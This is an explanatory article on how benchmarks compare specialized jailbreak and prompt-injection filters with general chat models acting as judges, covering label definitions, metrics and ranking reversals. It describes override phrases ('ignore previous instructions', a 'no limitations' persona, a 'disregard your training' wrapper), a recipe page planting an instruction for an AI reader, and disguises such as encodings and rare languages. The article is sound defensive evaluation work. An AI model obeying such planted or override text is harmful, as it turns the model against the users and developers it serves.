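# What comparisons between specialized attack filters and general chat models measure

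## Filters, chat models and the two kinds of error

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept almost any text, including text written to misuse them. Many developers therefore use a second model to check the first one's inputs or outputs. The second model can be a specialized filter, trained only to label text as an attack or as harmful. It can also be a general chat model, built to carry out all kinds of requests, with instructions to classify the text instead of answering it.

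Researchers compare specialized attack filters with general chat models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with known right labels, and their results conflict. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) ranked six general models above all five specialized products in its main table. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to that benchmark, found that the winner changes with the task. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that beat every frontier model they prompted, on test pages from the same collection as its training pages. The results conflict partly because papers use "attack", "detect" and even "specialized" to mean different things, so these terms need to be defined first.

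### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections

A harmful request asks, openly or in disguise, for content that a policy forbids. In Mariaccia and colleagues' test set, a question about secretly tracking a person's location is harmful, and one about what to do after a snakebite is benign.

A jailbreak is a user's prompt worded to make a model give an answer it would otherwise refuse to give. The documentation for Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial attack detector, includes a mild example in which the user tells the chatbot that it is now a different bot, named Yendys, which has no limitations. A filter for harmful content has no grounds to flag that message, because the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden yet, but a filter for jailbreaks should flag it. The question about tracking someone is the reverse case, because it is harmful but not disguised.

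Prompt injection is text written to replace the instructions an application should follow. In the direct form, the user types it. Suppose a company sets up a chat model as a translation tool, and a user tells it to write a poem about rain instead. In the indirect form, the text arrives in a web page, an email or the output of a tool. A recipe page might contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to end its summary with the word "pineapple". Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user who asked for this summary is the victim, because they didn't write the instruction and may never see it.

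Le, Goh and Tang (2026) explain in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* that injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's message and the tool's output all reach the model as a single stream of text, without adequate separation of privileges. A command from an untrusted page can therefore pass for one from the developer. With a plain chatbot, the usual result is bad text. An agent, meaning a model that can also use tools such as a browser or an email account, may send data or change files as the injected command directs.

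### What a filter is

The smallest filters are encoder classifiers, networks that read a text and output a category without generating any text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in two sizes, 22 million and 86 million parameters, and labels any string "benign" or "malicious". It also gives a score, which in Meta's example code is 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a blunt order to ignore previous instructions. The model reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps 400 words of English. For longer texts, Meta recommends splitting them into segments and scanning those in parallel. But an attack spread over two segments may look innocent in each, and each segment of a long harmless document is another chance for a false alarm.

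Other filters are language models trained further on labeled examples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 1.19 million samples. One variant writes its verdict as text ("safe", "controversial" or "unsafe"), along with a category of harm. Another has a small classifier attached that checks an answer token by token while the protected model produces it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two larger models, fine-tuned from the company's open chat models, that read a developer's written policy each time they classify something. The developer can change what such a filter forbids by editing the policy, while it is hard to change what an encoder forbids.

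With commercial services, the customer sends text to a vendor's interface and never sees the model. Microsoft says Prompt Shields returns two true-or-false values, one for whether it detected an attack and one for whether it filtered the text.

The line between specialized filters and general chat models is blurry. The highest-placed specialized product in the ranking by Mariaccia and colleagues was NVIDIA's NeMo, which in their setup was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. Since GPT-3.5 was not trained only to label text, a strict definition would put that entry with the general chat models, and the best specialized filter would then be eighth overall.

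### Where it sits and what it returns

Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform scan at four points: the user's input, an agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. At each point the developer chooses what to scan for, and the platform can block the text or, for plain models, only annotate it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defenses against jailbreaks, adds a position inside the protected model, where a guard reads the model's internal features during processing.

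What a filter can detect depends on where it is placed. An input filter has to recognize a disguised question, while an output filter may find the forbidden answer written in ordinary prose. A filter that reads only the user's message cannot catch the line planted in the recipe page, because that line arrives in the tool's response.

Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak against a guarded system as successful only if the guard lets the text through and the protected model then produces harmful content. They therefore distinguish the share of attacks that pass the guard from the attack success rate, which is the share that also produce harmful content. The success rate can be much lower because the protected model refuses some of the attacks that the guard missed.

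What comes back from a filter varies too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests several filters, describes Meta's Llama Guard as returning text labels and Alibaba's Octopus as returning a label, a numerical safety score and an explanation. Anyone who wants to rank such systems together has to force their replies into one format. *UniGuard* (2026) maps every label set onto "safe" and "unsafe". This looks like clerical work, but the middle label in Qwen3Guard shows how much can hang on it. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. With the 8-billion-parameter version on a test set called ToxicChat, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, the order flips, with 91.4 strict and 76.0 loose. The filter is the same in both modes, and only the reading of one word differs. (The score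 is F1, explained below.)

### Three jobs for a chat model

A general chat model can enter a comparison as a judge, which means it is given a text and instructions for classifying it. Mariaccia and colleagues used about the shortest possible prompt, which asks for a 0 if the text is benign and a 1 if it is harmful, with no explanation. Le and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, wrote a far longer one. It tells the judge to set aside any fictional or academic framing, categorize the remaining request, draft a verdict, criticize the draft, and then give a final verdict. Every chat model they tried scored higher with these instructions than with those in OpenAI's Guardrails library. A score for "GPT-5.1 as a judge" therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

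The same model can also be tested as an assistant. It receives the request as an ordinary message, with no instruction to classify it, and the benchmark counts how often it refuses to answer. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two widely used test sets, work this way. Waibl and colleagues warn against reusing prompts from these sets to grade filters, because attackers typically tuned those prompts against one particular target model.

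A chat model can also be tested as an agent, with a user's task to finish and an injection somewhere in the material. It succeeds if it carries on with the task without obeying the injection, and it doesn't have to flag the attack. In Chen and colleagues' agent tests, a separate model, GPT-5.4, judged from each agent's response and tool calls whether the agent had followed the injection.

A specialized filter can do only the first of these jobs, so the natural comparison is with a chat model acting as a judge. A refusal rate or an agent's success rate measures something different, even when it comes from the same model on the same text. Mariaccia and colleagues, for example, found that chat models answered requests that the same models had labeled harmful when asked to judge them.

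### The two-by-two table

A filter or a chat model can make two kinds of error when it judges an input. It can miss an attack or flag a harmless input. In a hypothetical example, a filter judges 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Attacks | Benign inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Let through | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The filter makes 10 errors of one kind, missed attacks, and 90 of the other, false alarms. Five quantities follow from the table.

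- The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks: 90 of 180, or 50%.
- The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.64. Some papers multiply it by 100.

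The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of precision and recall than an ordinary average is (that would be 0.70 here), so high recall alone doesn't give a filter a high F1. F1 also ignores the 810 benign inputs that the filter correctly let through. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does count them. It is 90% here, but a filter that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy on these inputs.

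Detection rate and false-positive rate each use a single column of the table. Precision and F1 use both columns, so they change when attacks become rarer, even if the filter behaves the same. A filter's operating point is its detection rate and false-positive rate at a given setting. If a filter returns a score, a developer can shift the operating point by changing the threshold above which an input is flagged. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and usually more missed attacks.

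A reader can often rebuild the table from published figures. Le and colleagues tested on 159 attacks and 770 benign prompts and reported precision, recall and F1 for each system. The counts below are calculated from those figures and do not appear in the paper. GPT-5.1 as a judge caught 125 attacks and flagged 3 benign prompts. Gemini 3 Flash caught 146 and flagged 37. GPT-5.1 has the higher F1, 0.87 to 0.85, but an organization that fears missed attacks more than annoyed users would probably choose Gemini 3 Flash. Meta's Prompt Guard also flagged 37 benign prompts but caught only 25 attacks, so Gemini 3 Flash was plainly better on this test.

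The result for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails is stranger. Its precision of 0.07 and recall of 0.37 imply that it caught 59 attacks and flagged 767 of the 770 benign prompts. This could be a true result, but it seems more likely that the two labels were swapped somewhere in the scoring. Reversing the labels would give 100 attacks caught, 3 false alarms and an F1 of about 0.76 instead of 0.12, which would move the product from last place to above both encoders and Qwen3Guard.

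### From a definition to a ranking

To compare systems, an evaluator defines what counts as an attack, collects inputs, gets each system's reply to each input, turns the replies into verdicts, combines each system's verdicts into a score, and ranks the systems by score. The study by Le and colleagues is small enough to trace through all six steps.

They cover both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and their judge's instructions also count requests for detailed methods of harm as attacks. Under those instructions, the judge flags a request to "explain how phishing works" but not a request to explain how to identify phishing emails. A filter trained to detect overridden instructions would flag neither, which would be correct under its makers' definition of an attack.

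The team picked the benign inputs by hand from real traffic to Singapore's public-service chatbots and included harmless texts that look like attacks, such as brusque orders to reformat a table. GPT-4o generated the attacks in an automated loop, writing prompts against citizen-facing chatbots and revising them based on the responses.

The team wrapped each text in long instructions before giving it to a chat model. Prompt Guard doesn't accept instructions, so it takes only the text.

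Each judge answered yes or no and gave its confidence as high, medium or low. The team converted these answers into six scores, from 0.0 for a confident "safe" to 1.0 for a confident "attack", and set the threshold at 0.5 for every system. This threshold reproduces a judge's yes or no, but it splits an encoder's continuous score at a point that may not suit the traffic.

The aggregate score was F1 over all 929 prompts. The earlier benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues instead bases half of the final score on leaving benign prompts alone and half on catching harmful ones.

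GPT-5.1 had the highest F1 and took about four seconds per prompt. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest detection rate, and the encoders were the fastest, at 0.04 seconds on a laptop chip. Instead of any of these, GovTech uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for the guard on Singapore's public-service chatbots. That model had an F1 of 0.84 and took 1.5 seconds.

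## What counts as an attack

A benchmark needs a rule for deciding which texts are attacks. The rule can be about form, where an attack is a text that tries to override a model's instructions, or about harm, where an attack is a text that asks for something harmful.

Meta's Prompt Guard filters classify prompts by form. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card for the smaller of the two current versions, defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. Mariaccia and colleagues classified prompts by harm, and their one-line judge prompt doesn't mention instructions or disguises.

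The two rules give different labels to some quite ordinary cases.

| Text | Rule about form | Rule about harm |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question about treating a snakebite | Benign | Benign |
| A plain question about secretly tracking someone | Benign | Attack |
| A role-play template that cancels the model's rules, followed by a question about baking bread | Attack | Benign |
| The same template, followed by the question about tracking someone | Attack | Attack |

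A perfect filter for form and a perfect judge of harm would disagree on every text in the two middle rows. A benchmark that has many such texts and labels them by harm can rank an excellent filter for form below a mediocre judge of harm. Labeling them by form instead can reverse the ranking.

Definitions of an attack based on form also vary. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first version of the filter, lists separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. It defines an injection as any out-of-place command aimed at a language model, and its example is a polite request, planted in a website, to recommend one product over all others. That request probably doesn't count as an attack for the second version, which has no injection label. Meta's *Prompt Guard 2* explains that the company narrowed the filter's scope to explicit jailbreaking techniques, meaning the patterns and phrases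 that jailbreaks commonly use. Yet Meta's *Prompt Guard*, the page for developers, still lists injections that exploit third-party data among the attacks that applications face.

### The 2025 benchmark: harm by disguise

Mariaccia and colleagues sorted the prompts in their 2025 benchmark, BELLS, by level of harm (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether they were plain requests or jailbreaks. The 990 plain prompts include 330 at each level of harm, and the harmful ones are spread evenly over 11 categories such as fraud, privacy and physical harm.

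The team then disguised prompts in three ways to produce more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Narrative jailbreaks put the request inside a story or role-play. Syntactic jailbreaks reverse or encode the text. Generative jailbreaks use a second model to keep rewriting the request until a version works.

GPT-4 labeled the prompts first, and human reviewers then checked the borderline and harmful ones. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's role in labeling may have given it a slight advantage when it later served as a judge on the same benchmark.

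They ran the tests in January and February 2025, so the results are history as far as particular models go. GPT-4 came first of 11 ranked systems, with a score of 0.926 out of 1. The half of the score that rewards catching harmful prompts is split evenly between jailbreaks and plain requests. (Giving the other half to benign prompts amounts to a judgment about what false alarms cost.)

The main results table has one column for the detection rate on plain harmful prompts and another for the rate on jailbreaks, and the two headings appear to be swapped. A second table breaks down the results on plain harmful prompts into 11 categories. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, averages 66.5% across them, which is exactly the figure the main table gives for jailbreaks. For seven other systems, the corresponding figures match to within about a percentage point. The paper's text also fits a swap, since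 it describes filters that recognize known jailbreaks but miss blunt harmful questions. The overall scores are unaffected because both columns have the same weight.

With the headings exchanged, the results show that LLM Guard, an open-source filter from Protect AI, caught 79.9% of the jailbreaks and 0.2% of the plain harmful questions. Its jailbreak coverage also has a gap. Mariaccia and colleagues weighted the three families at about 0.70 for narrative, 0.19 for syntactic and 0.11 for generative jailbreaks, so a filter that caught every narrative and generative jailbreak but no syntactic ones would score 81%. LLM Guard's score is close to that, and the paper reports that the filter failed on basic encodings.

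The table below gives the rates under the corrected headings. The two right-hand columns are recalculated from the paper's rates and don't appear in the paper itself. Each gives equal weight to one kind of harmful prompt and to leaving benign prompts alone.

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged | Published rank | Rank on jailbreaks only | Rank on plain prompts only |
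|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 2 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 7.2% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.7% | 11.5% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 8 | 6 | 8 |
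| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 11 | 9 | 10 |

LLM Guard rises from ninth place to fourth if only jailbreaks count, and drops to last if only plain prompts do. Mistral Large moves the other way, and GPT-4 stays first throughout. The choice of prompts therefore affects how specialized filters compare with general models. In the published ranking, every specialized filter is behind all six general models, but on jailbreaks alone LLM Guard is ahead of three of them.

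Fourth place is probably too high, though, because none of the benign prompts in this calculation were disguised. A filter that flags every role-play template and nothing else would do very well on a test where only the attacks use role-play templates. Mariaccia and colleagues also put benign requests into jailbreak form, and they report that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard distinguished poorly between benign and harmful content, especially when it was disguised. They left those prompts out of the score because, they say, there is no consensus on how a filter should treat them.

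### Is it fair to test a jailbreak filter on plain questions?

Mariaccia and colleagues expected this objection. They write that real misuse filters must deal with "a broad threat surface", so a general test shows how a product performs outside its advertised niche and encourages vendors to be clear about its scope.

This is a good answer for a buyer who plans to rely on one filter. A company that installed Prompt Guard believing it blocks misuse would have caught about one in 20 plain harmful questions, and it should know that before paying.

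The comparison is a weaker answer to the question in the paper's title. The title's "bitter lesson" is an old claim in AI research that general methods eventually beat specialized ones. Testing that claim on jailbreak filters would require comparing them with general models at detecting jailbreaks. If a filter scores zero on a task that its makers excluded, the score reflects its scope and tells us little about whether specialized training works. Meta, for example, has separate filters for the two jobs, Prompt Guard for form and Llama Guard for harmful content, so the natural comparison would be between a general judge and both filters together. Mariaccia and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 only on plain prompts and never scored the pair.

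A filter may also be needed mainly for disguised requests if the protected model refuses most plain ones by itself, which not every chat model does.

### The 2026 benchmark: separate tests for separate jobs

BELLS-O, published in June 2026, avoids much of this problem by keeping separate leaderboards for content moderation, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and by running each specialized filter only on the job it was built for. Lakera Guard, built for both moderation and attack detection, appears on all three leaderboards, as do most of the general models. Waibl and colleagues first presented BELLS-O with 28 systems, and the current version has 33 from 17 developers.

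In the moderation test, systems classify either plain requests, 1,100 harmful and 300 benign, or pairs of a request and a response. The best specialized filters and the best general chat models detect harmful content at similar rates, between about 93% and 96%. On requests, the 8-billion-parameter filter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and flagged no benign prompts, while gpt-oss-120b, an open chat model from OpenAI, caught 93.5% and flagged 0.3% of benign prompts. On responses, Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral, had the highest detection rate, 96.1%, but also flagged 6.9% of the benign responses. Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% and flagged no benign responses.

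Waibl and colleagues tested the differences among the leaders prompt by prompt and found none between a specialized filter and a general model that was statistically significant. That doesn't prove the systems equal, but it leaves little room for a lesson about either kind. (The specialized filters do answer faster.)

The tie also comes from prompts that were easy to label. Waibl and colleagues kept only those that were unambiguously harmful or unambiguously benign, and two of the researchers had to approve each one. The ranking could change on borderline requests, where reasonable policies differ.

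The other two leaderboards have clear but different winners. The table shows the two specialized filters that did best on injection, Lakera Guard and PIGuard (an open detector for prompt injection), alongside two of the strongest general models. FPR is the false-positive rate.

| System | Kind | Jailbreaks detected | FPR, jailbreak test | Injections detected | FPR, injection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
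| Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Specialized | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 66.2% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% |

General models do much better than specialized filters on jailbreaks once false alarms are counted. On injection, no general model catches more than 69.2% of attacks, while the specialized filter PIGuard catches 92.1% with almost no false alarms. Two choices by Waibl and colleagues, one about labels and one about the judge prompt, account for much of this pattern. The results therefore don't by themselves show that general models understand jailbreaks and specialized filters understand injections.

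### A harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper

For their own jailbreak set, Waibl and colleagues applied the same 13 jailbreak techniques, from encodings and translations to invented scenarios, to 620 harmful requests and 100 benign ones. They labeled the disguised benign requests benign because they wanted to evaluate harmful intent, not adversarial form. Mariaccia is an author of both benchmarks, and prompts that were too ambiguous to score in 2025 became half of the test in 2026.

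This one decision produces Lakera Guard's false-positive rate of 81.9%. Under a rule about form, the same flags would be correct detections. The effect is easy to calculate for the team's own set of 6,406 wrapped prompts. With their labels, Lakera Guard detects 85.7% at a false-positive rate of 53.6%, and GPT-5.2 detects 84.4% at 7.8%, so GPT-5.2 is obviously better. If every wrapped prompt counted as an attack, Lakera Guard would have caught 81% of them and GPT-5.2 only 74%. (These last two figures are recalculated from the published rates.)

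A different rule for what counts as an attack wouldn't account for all of Lakera Guard's false positives. In the moderation test, it flagged 20.3% of the plain benign requests, which have no wrapper, while most other systems flagged fewer than 1%. PIGuard is a clearer example of a filter that responds to form. It flagged 58.5% of the benign prompts in the jailbreak test and 0.3% of those in the injection test, so whether it looks usable depends on which benign prompts a test includes.

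The labels also affect how many attacks a filter is counted as missing. Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 detected 0% of the harmful requests that Waibl and colleagues had encoded, for example by replacing letters with digits, and less than 1% of those they had translated into languages such as Zulu. This is a terrible result for a buyer worried about harmful answers, but it is mostly correct by Meta's definition, because a harmful question in Zulu doesn't try to override anybody's instructions.

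Form still has some effect on general models when they are asked to judge harm. One technique puts the request inside text that looks like a configuration file, with a line telling the model to disregard its training. GPT-5.2 flagged 48% of the benign requests in this wrapper and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 71%, although neither flagged any of the benign requests in the encoded set. Perhaps the models treat an order to drop all safeguards as harmful in itself, even when the request is benign. That would be a defensible reading of "harmful", and it would mean that the two rules can be hard to separate within a single prompt.

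Three of the four jailbreak collections in BELLS-O include benign prompts. The fourth is a set of 1,364 jailbreaks collected from real use, all of which count as attacks. It is the only collection on which the specialized filters have a higher median detection rate than the general chat models, at 91.8% to 73.1% (medians recalculated from the published results). The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 93.1% of these prompts, and GPT-5.4 caught 73.6%. The filters are probably helped by familiar wording and by the lack of harmless prompts in the same style, since flagging a prompt for its form is never a mistake when every prompt with that form is an attack.

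### Judges asked about harm and graded on injection

The second choice is the question put to the general models. In all their tests, Waibl and colleagues gave every general model the same short prompt, asking whether the text is harmful. This question fits the labels in the jailbreak test, which are about harm, but not those in the injection test. For example, a command that replaces a translation tool's instructions with a request for a poem is an injection, but the correct answer to whether it is harmful is no, and the benchmark counts that answer as a missed attack.

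The results on the two injection collections fit this explanation. One, from the company deepset, mixes English and German prompts, and its payloads would often do little harm. PIGuard caught 85.2% of the attacks in it, while the best general model caught 50% and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 5%. On the other collection, Malignant, PIGuard caught 99.0%, GPT-5.2 96.0% and gpt-oss-120b 93.9%. The two specialized filters' large lead comes almost entirely from the deepset prompts.

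Waibl and colleagues point this out and write that a different prompt or test set could materially reorder the results. Nobody has rerun their injection test with a judge prompt about injection, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain. Le and colleagues did use a judge prompt that covers injections, and general models did far better than Prompt Guard in their study. But that study used other test prompts and didn't include PIGuard or Lakera Guard. Rerunning the test by Waibl and colleagues with an injection-specific judge prompt would take few resources. Until someone does, the injection leaderboard is best read as a comparison between filters for injection and judges of harm.

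Three of the specialized filters, LLM Guard and the two Prompt Guard models, detected fewer injections than several general models did. On the deepset prompts, the larger Prompt Guard caught 22.8%, which is unsurprising because Meta had by then limited it to explicit jailbreaking patterns.

The division into leaderboards also affects which system wins. Waibl and colleagues assigned the Malignant collection to prompt injection after looking through it by hand, and they average over the collections within each test. PIGuard wins on injection, but GPT-5.2 would do better if all six collections were pooled with equal weight into one test of "prompt attacks". GPT-5.2 would then have a detection rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 10%, against 79% and 35% for PIGuard (also a recalculation).

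### Arguments for each rule

The best argument for labeling by form is that few people with innocent purposes paste in a template saying that a chatbot has no rules. Blocking such a template does little harm even when the question at the end is a harmless one about bread, and someone may next use the template to ask a harmful one. Labeling by form also avoids having to settle what is harmful. And if the protected model reliably refuses plain harmful requests, the filter needs to catch the disguise.

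The main counterargument is that many harmless texts have the form of an attack. People write fiction with nested stories and characters who break rules. The clearest example in BELLS-O is the use of less common languages. BELLS-O treats translation into these languages as a jailbreak technique because safety training is thinner there, but millions of people ordinarily write in them. LLM Guard flagged 36.4% of the benign requests in these languages and Lakera Guard flagged 20.2%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.2. A rule that counts those flags as successes would be hard to defend to the people who wrote the requests.

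Attackers can also invent new forms faster than anyone can list them, while the harmful request inside stays the same. This favors a rule based on harm if the judge can understand the disguised request, but often it can't. When Waibl and colleagues drew their requests as pictures made of keyboard characters, the median general model detected 10.1% of the harmful ones. LLM Guard and PIGuard were the only filters that caught most of them, but they also flagged at least 88% of the benign ones, presumably because they reacted to the text's odd appearance rather than its meaning.

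Which rule is better seems to depend on where the text comes from. A rule about harm is usually fairer for messages that users write themselves, because users are entitled to give instructions and to phrase them strangely. For web pages and tool output, a rule about form makes more sense, because a command to the model is out of place there however harmless it sounds. The owner of a shopping assistant doesn't want it to obey a planted product recommendation, for example, but a judge asked about harm would have no reason to flag it. Meta similarly suggested using the injection label of its first Prompt Guard to filter third-party data.

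Neither Meta nor Waibl and colleagues label by outcome, which would mean counting only the texts that make a model misbehave. A prompt that fails against one model may work against another, and Waibl and colleagues argue that a filter should block anything that could be dangerous without having to predict whether it would succeed.

### When the policies differ

A benchmark that labels by harm still needs a policy that defines harm, and the systems it tests have policies of their own. This problem arose in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first filter for harmful content. The filter had a category for guns and illegal weapons, but the Perspective API, an older moderation service in the comparison, focused on toxicity and had no such category. Each public test set had yet another list of categories.

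Earlier researchers had tried to match the categories of different systems by hand. Inan and colleagues decided against it because some categories have no clear counterpart, or none at all. Two policies that share a category may also disagree about which content in it is forbidden.

They scored the systems in three other ways instead. The simplest ignores categories. If a service gives a text a separate score for each of its categories, the overall score is the highest of them:

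score(text) = max(score₁, score₂, …, scoreₙ)

Any flag on a harmful text counts as a success, even if the service gives the wrong reason. For example, it counts if the service flags a question about weapons as hate speech.

Another method, one-versus-all, tests one category at a time. In a test for weapons, only texts about weapons count as positives, and everything else counts as negative, including texts that are harmful in some other way. This strict method only makes sense for a filter that can be set to detect only weapons, which is possible with Llama Guard because its policy is part of the prompt, but not with older services that have fixed categories.

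For those services, Inan and colleagues used one-versus-benign, which drops texts that are harmful in other ways, leaving only benign texts as negatives. Suppose a test set has 100 questions about weapons, 100 about violence and 800 benign ones, and a service flags all 200 harmful questions under one broad heading. In a one-versus-all test for weapons, half of its flags are false alarms, so its precision is 50%. In a one-versus-benign test, the questions about violence are removed and its precision is 100%. Inan and colleagues warn that the method may remove the negatives that are hardest to tell apart from the target and so can give optimistic results, which in this case benefited Llama Guard's competitors.

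Llama Guard had its own advantage because it could be given the test's policy. Inan and colleagues had trained it to follow whatever list of categories it received. In some training examples they removed categories that the text didn't violate, and in others they removed the categories it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". When they tested the filter on public datasets, they put each dataset's categories into the prompt. Whether this is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A buyer with an unusual policy would benefit from a filter that can adapt to it, but the results are weaker evidence of which system is better at recognizing harm under a policy they all share.

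Neither BELLS nor BELLS-O gives general models its policy. The models are given only the word "harmful" and have to interpret it, while specialized filters apply the definitions they were trained on. Each system therefore does best where its definition of harm matches the benchmark's. In the 2025 results, general models caught nearly all requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but GPT-4 caught 30% of the harmful prompts in a category called "expert advice" and DeepSeek V3 caught 3.3%. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate in that category, 46.7%, although its average across categories was lower than every general model's. Lakera Guard had the highest rate on prompts about government decisions, 80%. Mariaccia and colleagues drew their categories partly from AI companies' usage policies, and a request for expert advice may well break such a policy without seeming harmful to anyone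 who hasn't read it.

BELLS-O shows the same unevenness in both specialized filters and general models. Microsoft's moderation service caught 93% of the harmful prompts about sexual content and 90% of the hate speech, but only 7% of the requests for help with hacking (from a single run). It looks more like a detector with a narrower policy than a poor detector. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model, caught 95% of the requests that could endanger children but only 38.2% of those about self-harm.

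Telling the models the policy doesn't reliably fix this. Waibl and colleagues compared three judge prompts on the moderation requests. One was the short question about harm, another asked at more length whether answering would violate general usage policies, and the last added the benchmark's 11 categories. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% with the short prompt to 89.8% with the one that included the categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% with the short prompt to 84.5% with either longer one. They used the short prompt for every model to stay neutral, and they acknowledge that this understates what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do.

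Qwen3Guard's first place in the request test also depends on policy. Waibl and colleagues scored it in strict mode, where "controversial" counts as harmful. If both sizes of the filter had been scored in loose mode, the larger one would have caught 82.3% of the harmful requests instead of 94.9% and dropped to 16th out of 24.

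## How test data and setup can favor one side

Two benchmarks with the same definition of an attack can still rank the same systems in opposite orders, often because of their test inputs. Some systems were trained on very similar inputs, and some benchmark makers used one of the tested systems to write or label the test inputs. How an evaluator presents an input also matters, since a small filter may process only the start of a text that a chat model processes in full.

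### Filters tested on familiar inputs

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examines whether a filter's score on a public benchmark predicts how well it works inside an agent. The study covers fifteen specialized prompt injection filters, released between 2023 and 2026, and two small general chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, used as judges. Each judge received the user's request and one tool output, and had to determine whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for.

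The public benchmark was BIPIA, a set of emails, tables and programming answers, some with planted instructions. A filter inside an agent reads different material, mostly records and short confirmations from tools such as a calendar or a bank account. Liu collected such material from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and team chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline.

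Each task in both environments comes with a list of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack in the environment, so the outputs had to be benign. For the attacked versions, Liu planted an instruction in the environment (in τ-bench, inside product names, which an outside seller might control), ran the same calls again, and labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the exact text of the attack, but AgentDojo breaks up long lines when it prints them. As a result, every output containing one common attack was labeled benign, and a filter that caught those attacks would have been scored as raising false alarms.

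The table shows the share of injections that eight of the systems caught when Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of the benign inputs.

| System | Kind | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Specialized | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | Specialized | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | Specialized | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | Specialized | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
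| Prismor | Specialized | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | Specialized | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard comes first on BIPIA and thirteenth of the fifteen filters on AgentDojo. Liu measured how well whole rankings agree with a statistic called Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of filters and check whether both tests put the same one ahead:

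tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. The 15 filters make 105 pairs, of which 53 have the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 have the opposite order (counted from Liu's published rates), so tau is 1/105, or 0.01. Knowing which of two filters did better on BIPIA therefore barely helps predict which will do better on AgentDojo. Tau is 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, which is not statistically significant with so few filters. Rankings by false alarms agree more, with a tau of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks.

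The choice of benchmark can also determine whether a filter or a judge scores higher. PIGuard beats the Qwen judge by 95% to 15% on BIPIA but loses to it by 2% to 57% on AgentDojo. Liu notes that Mozilla.ai relied on BIPIA's emails and tables when it concluded, in a 2025 test of nine open filters, that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

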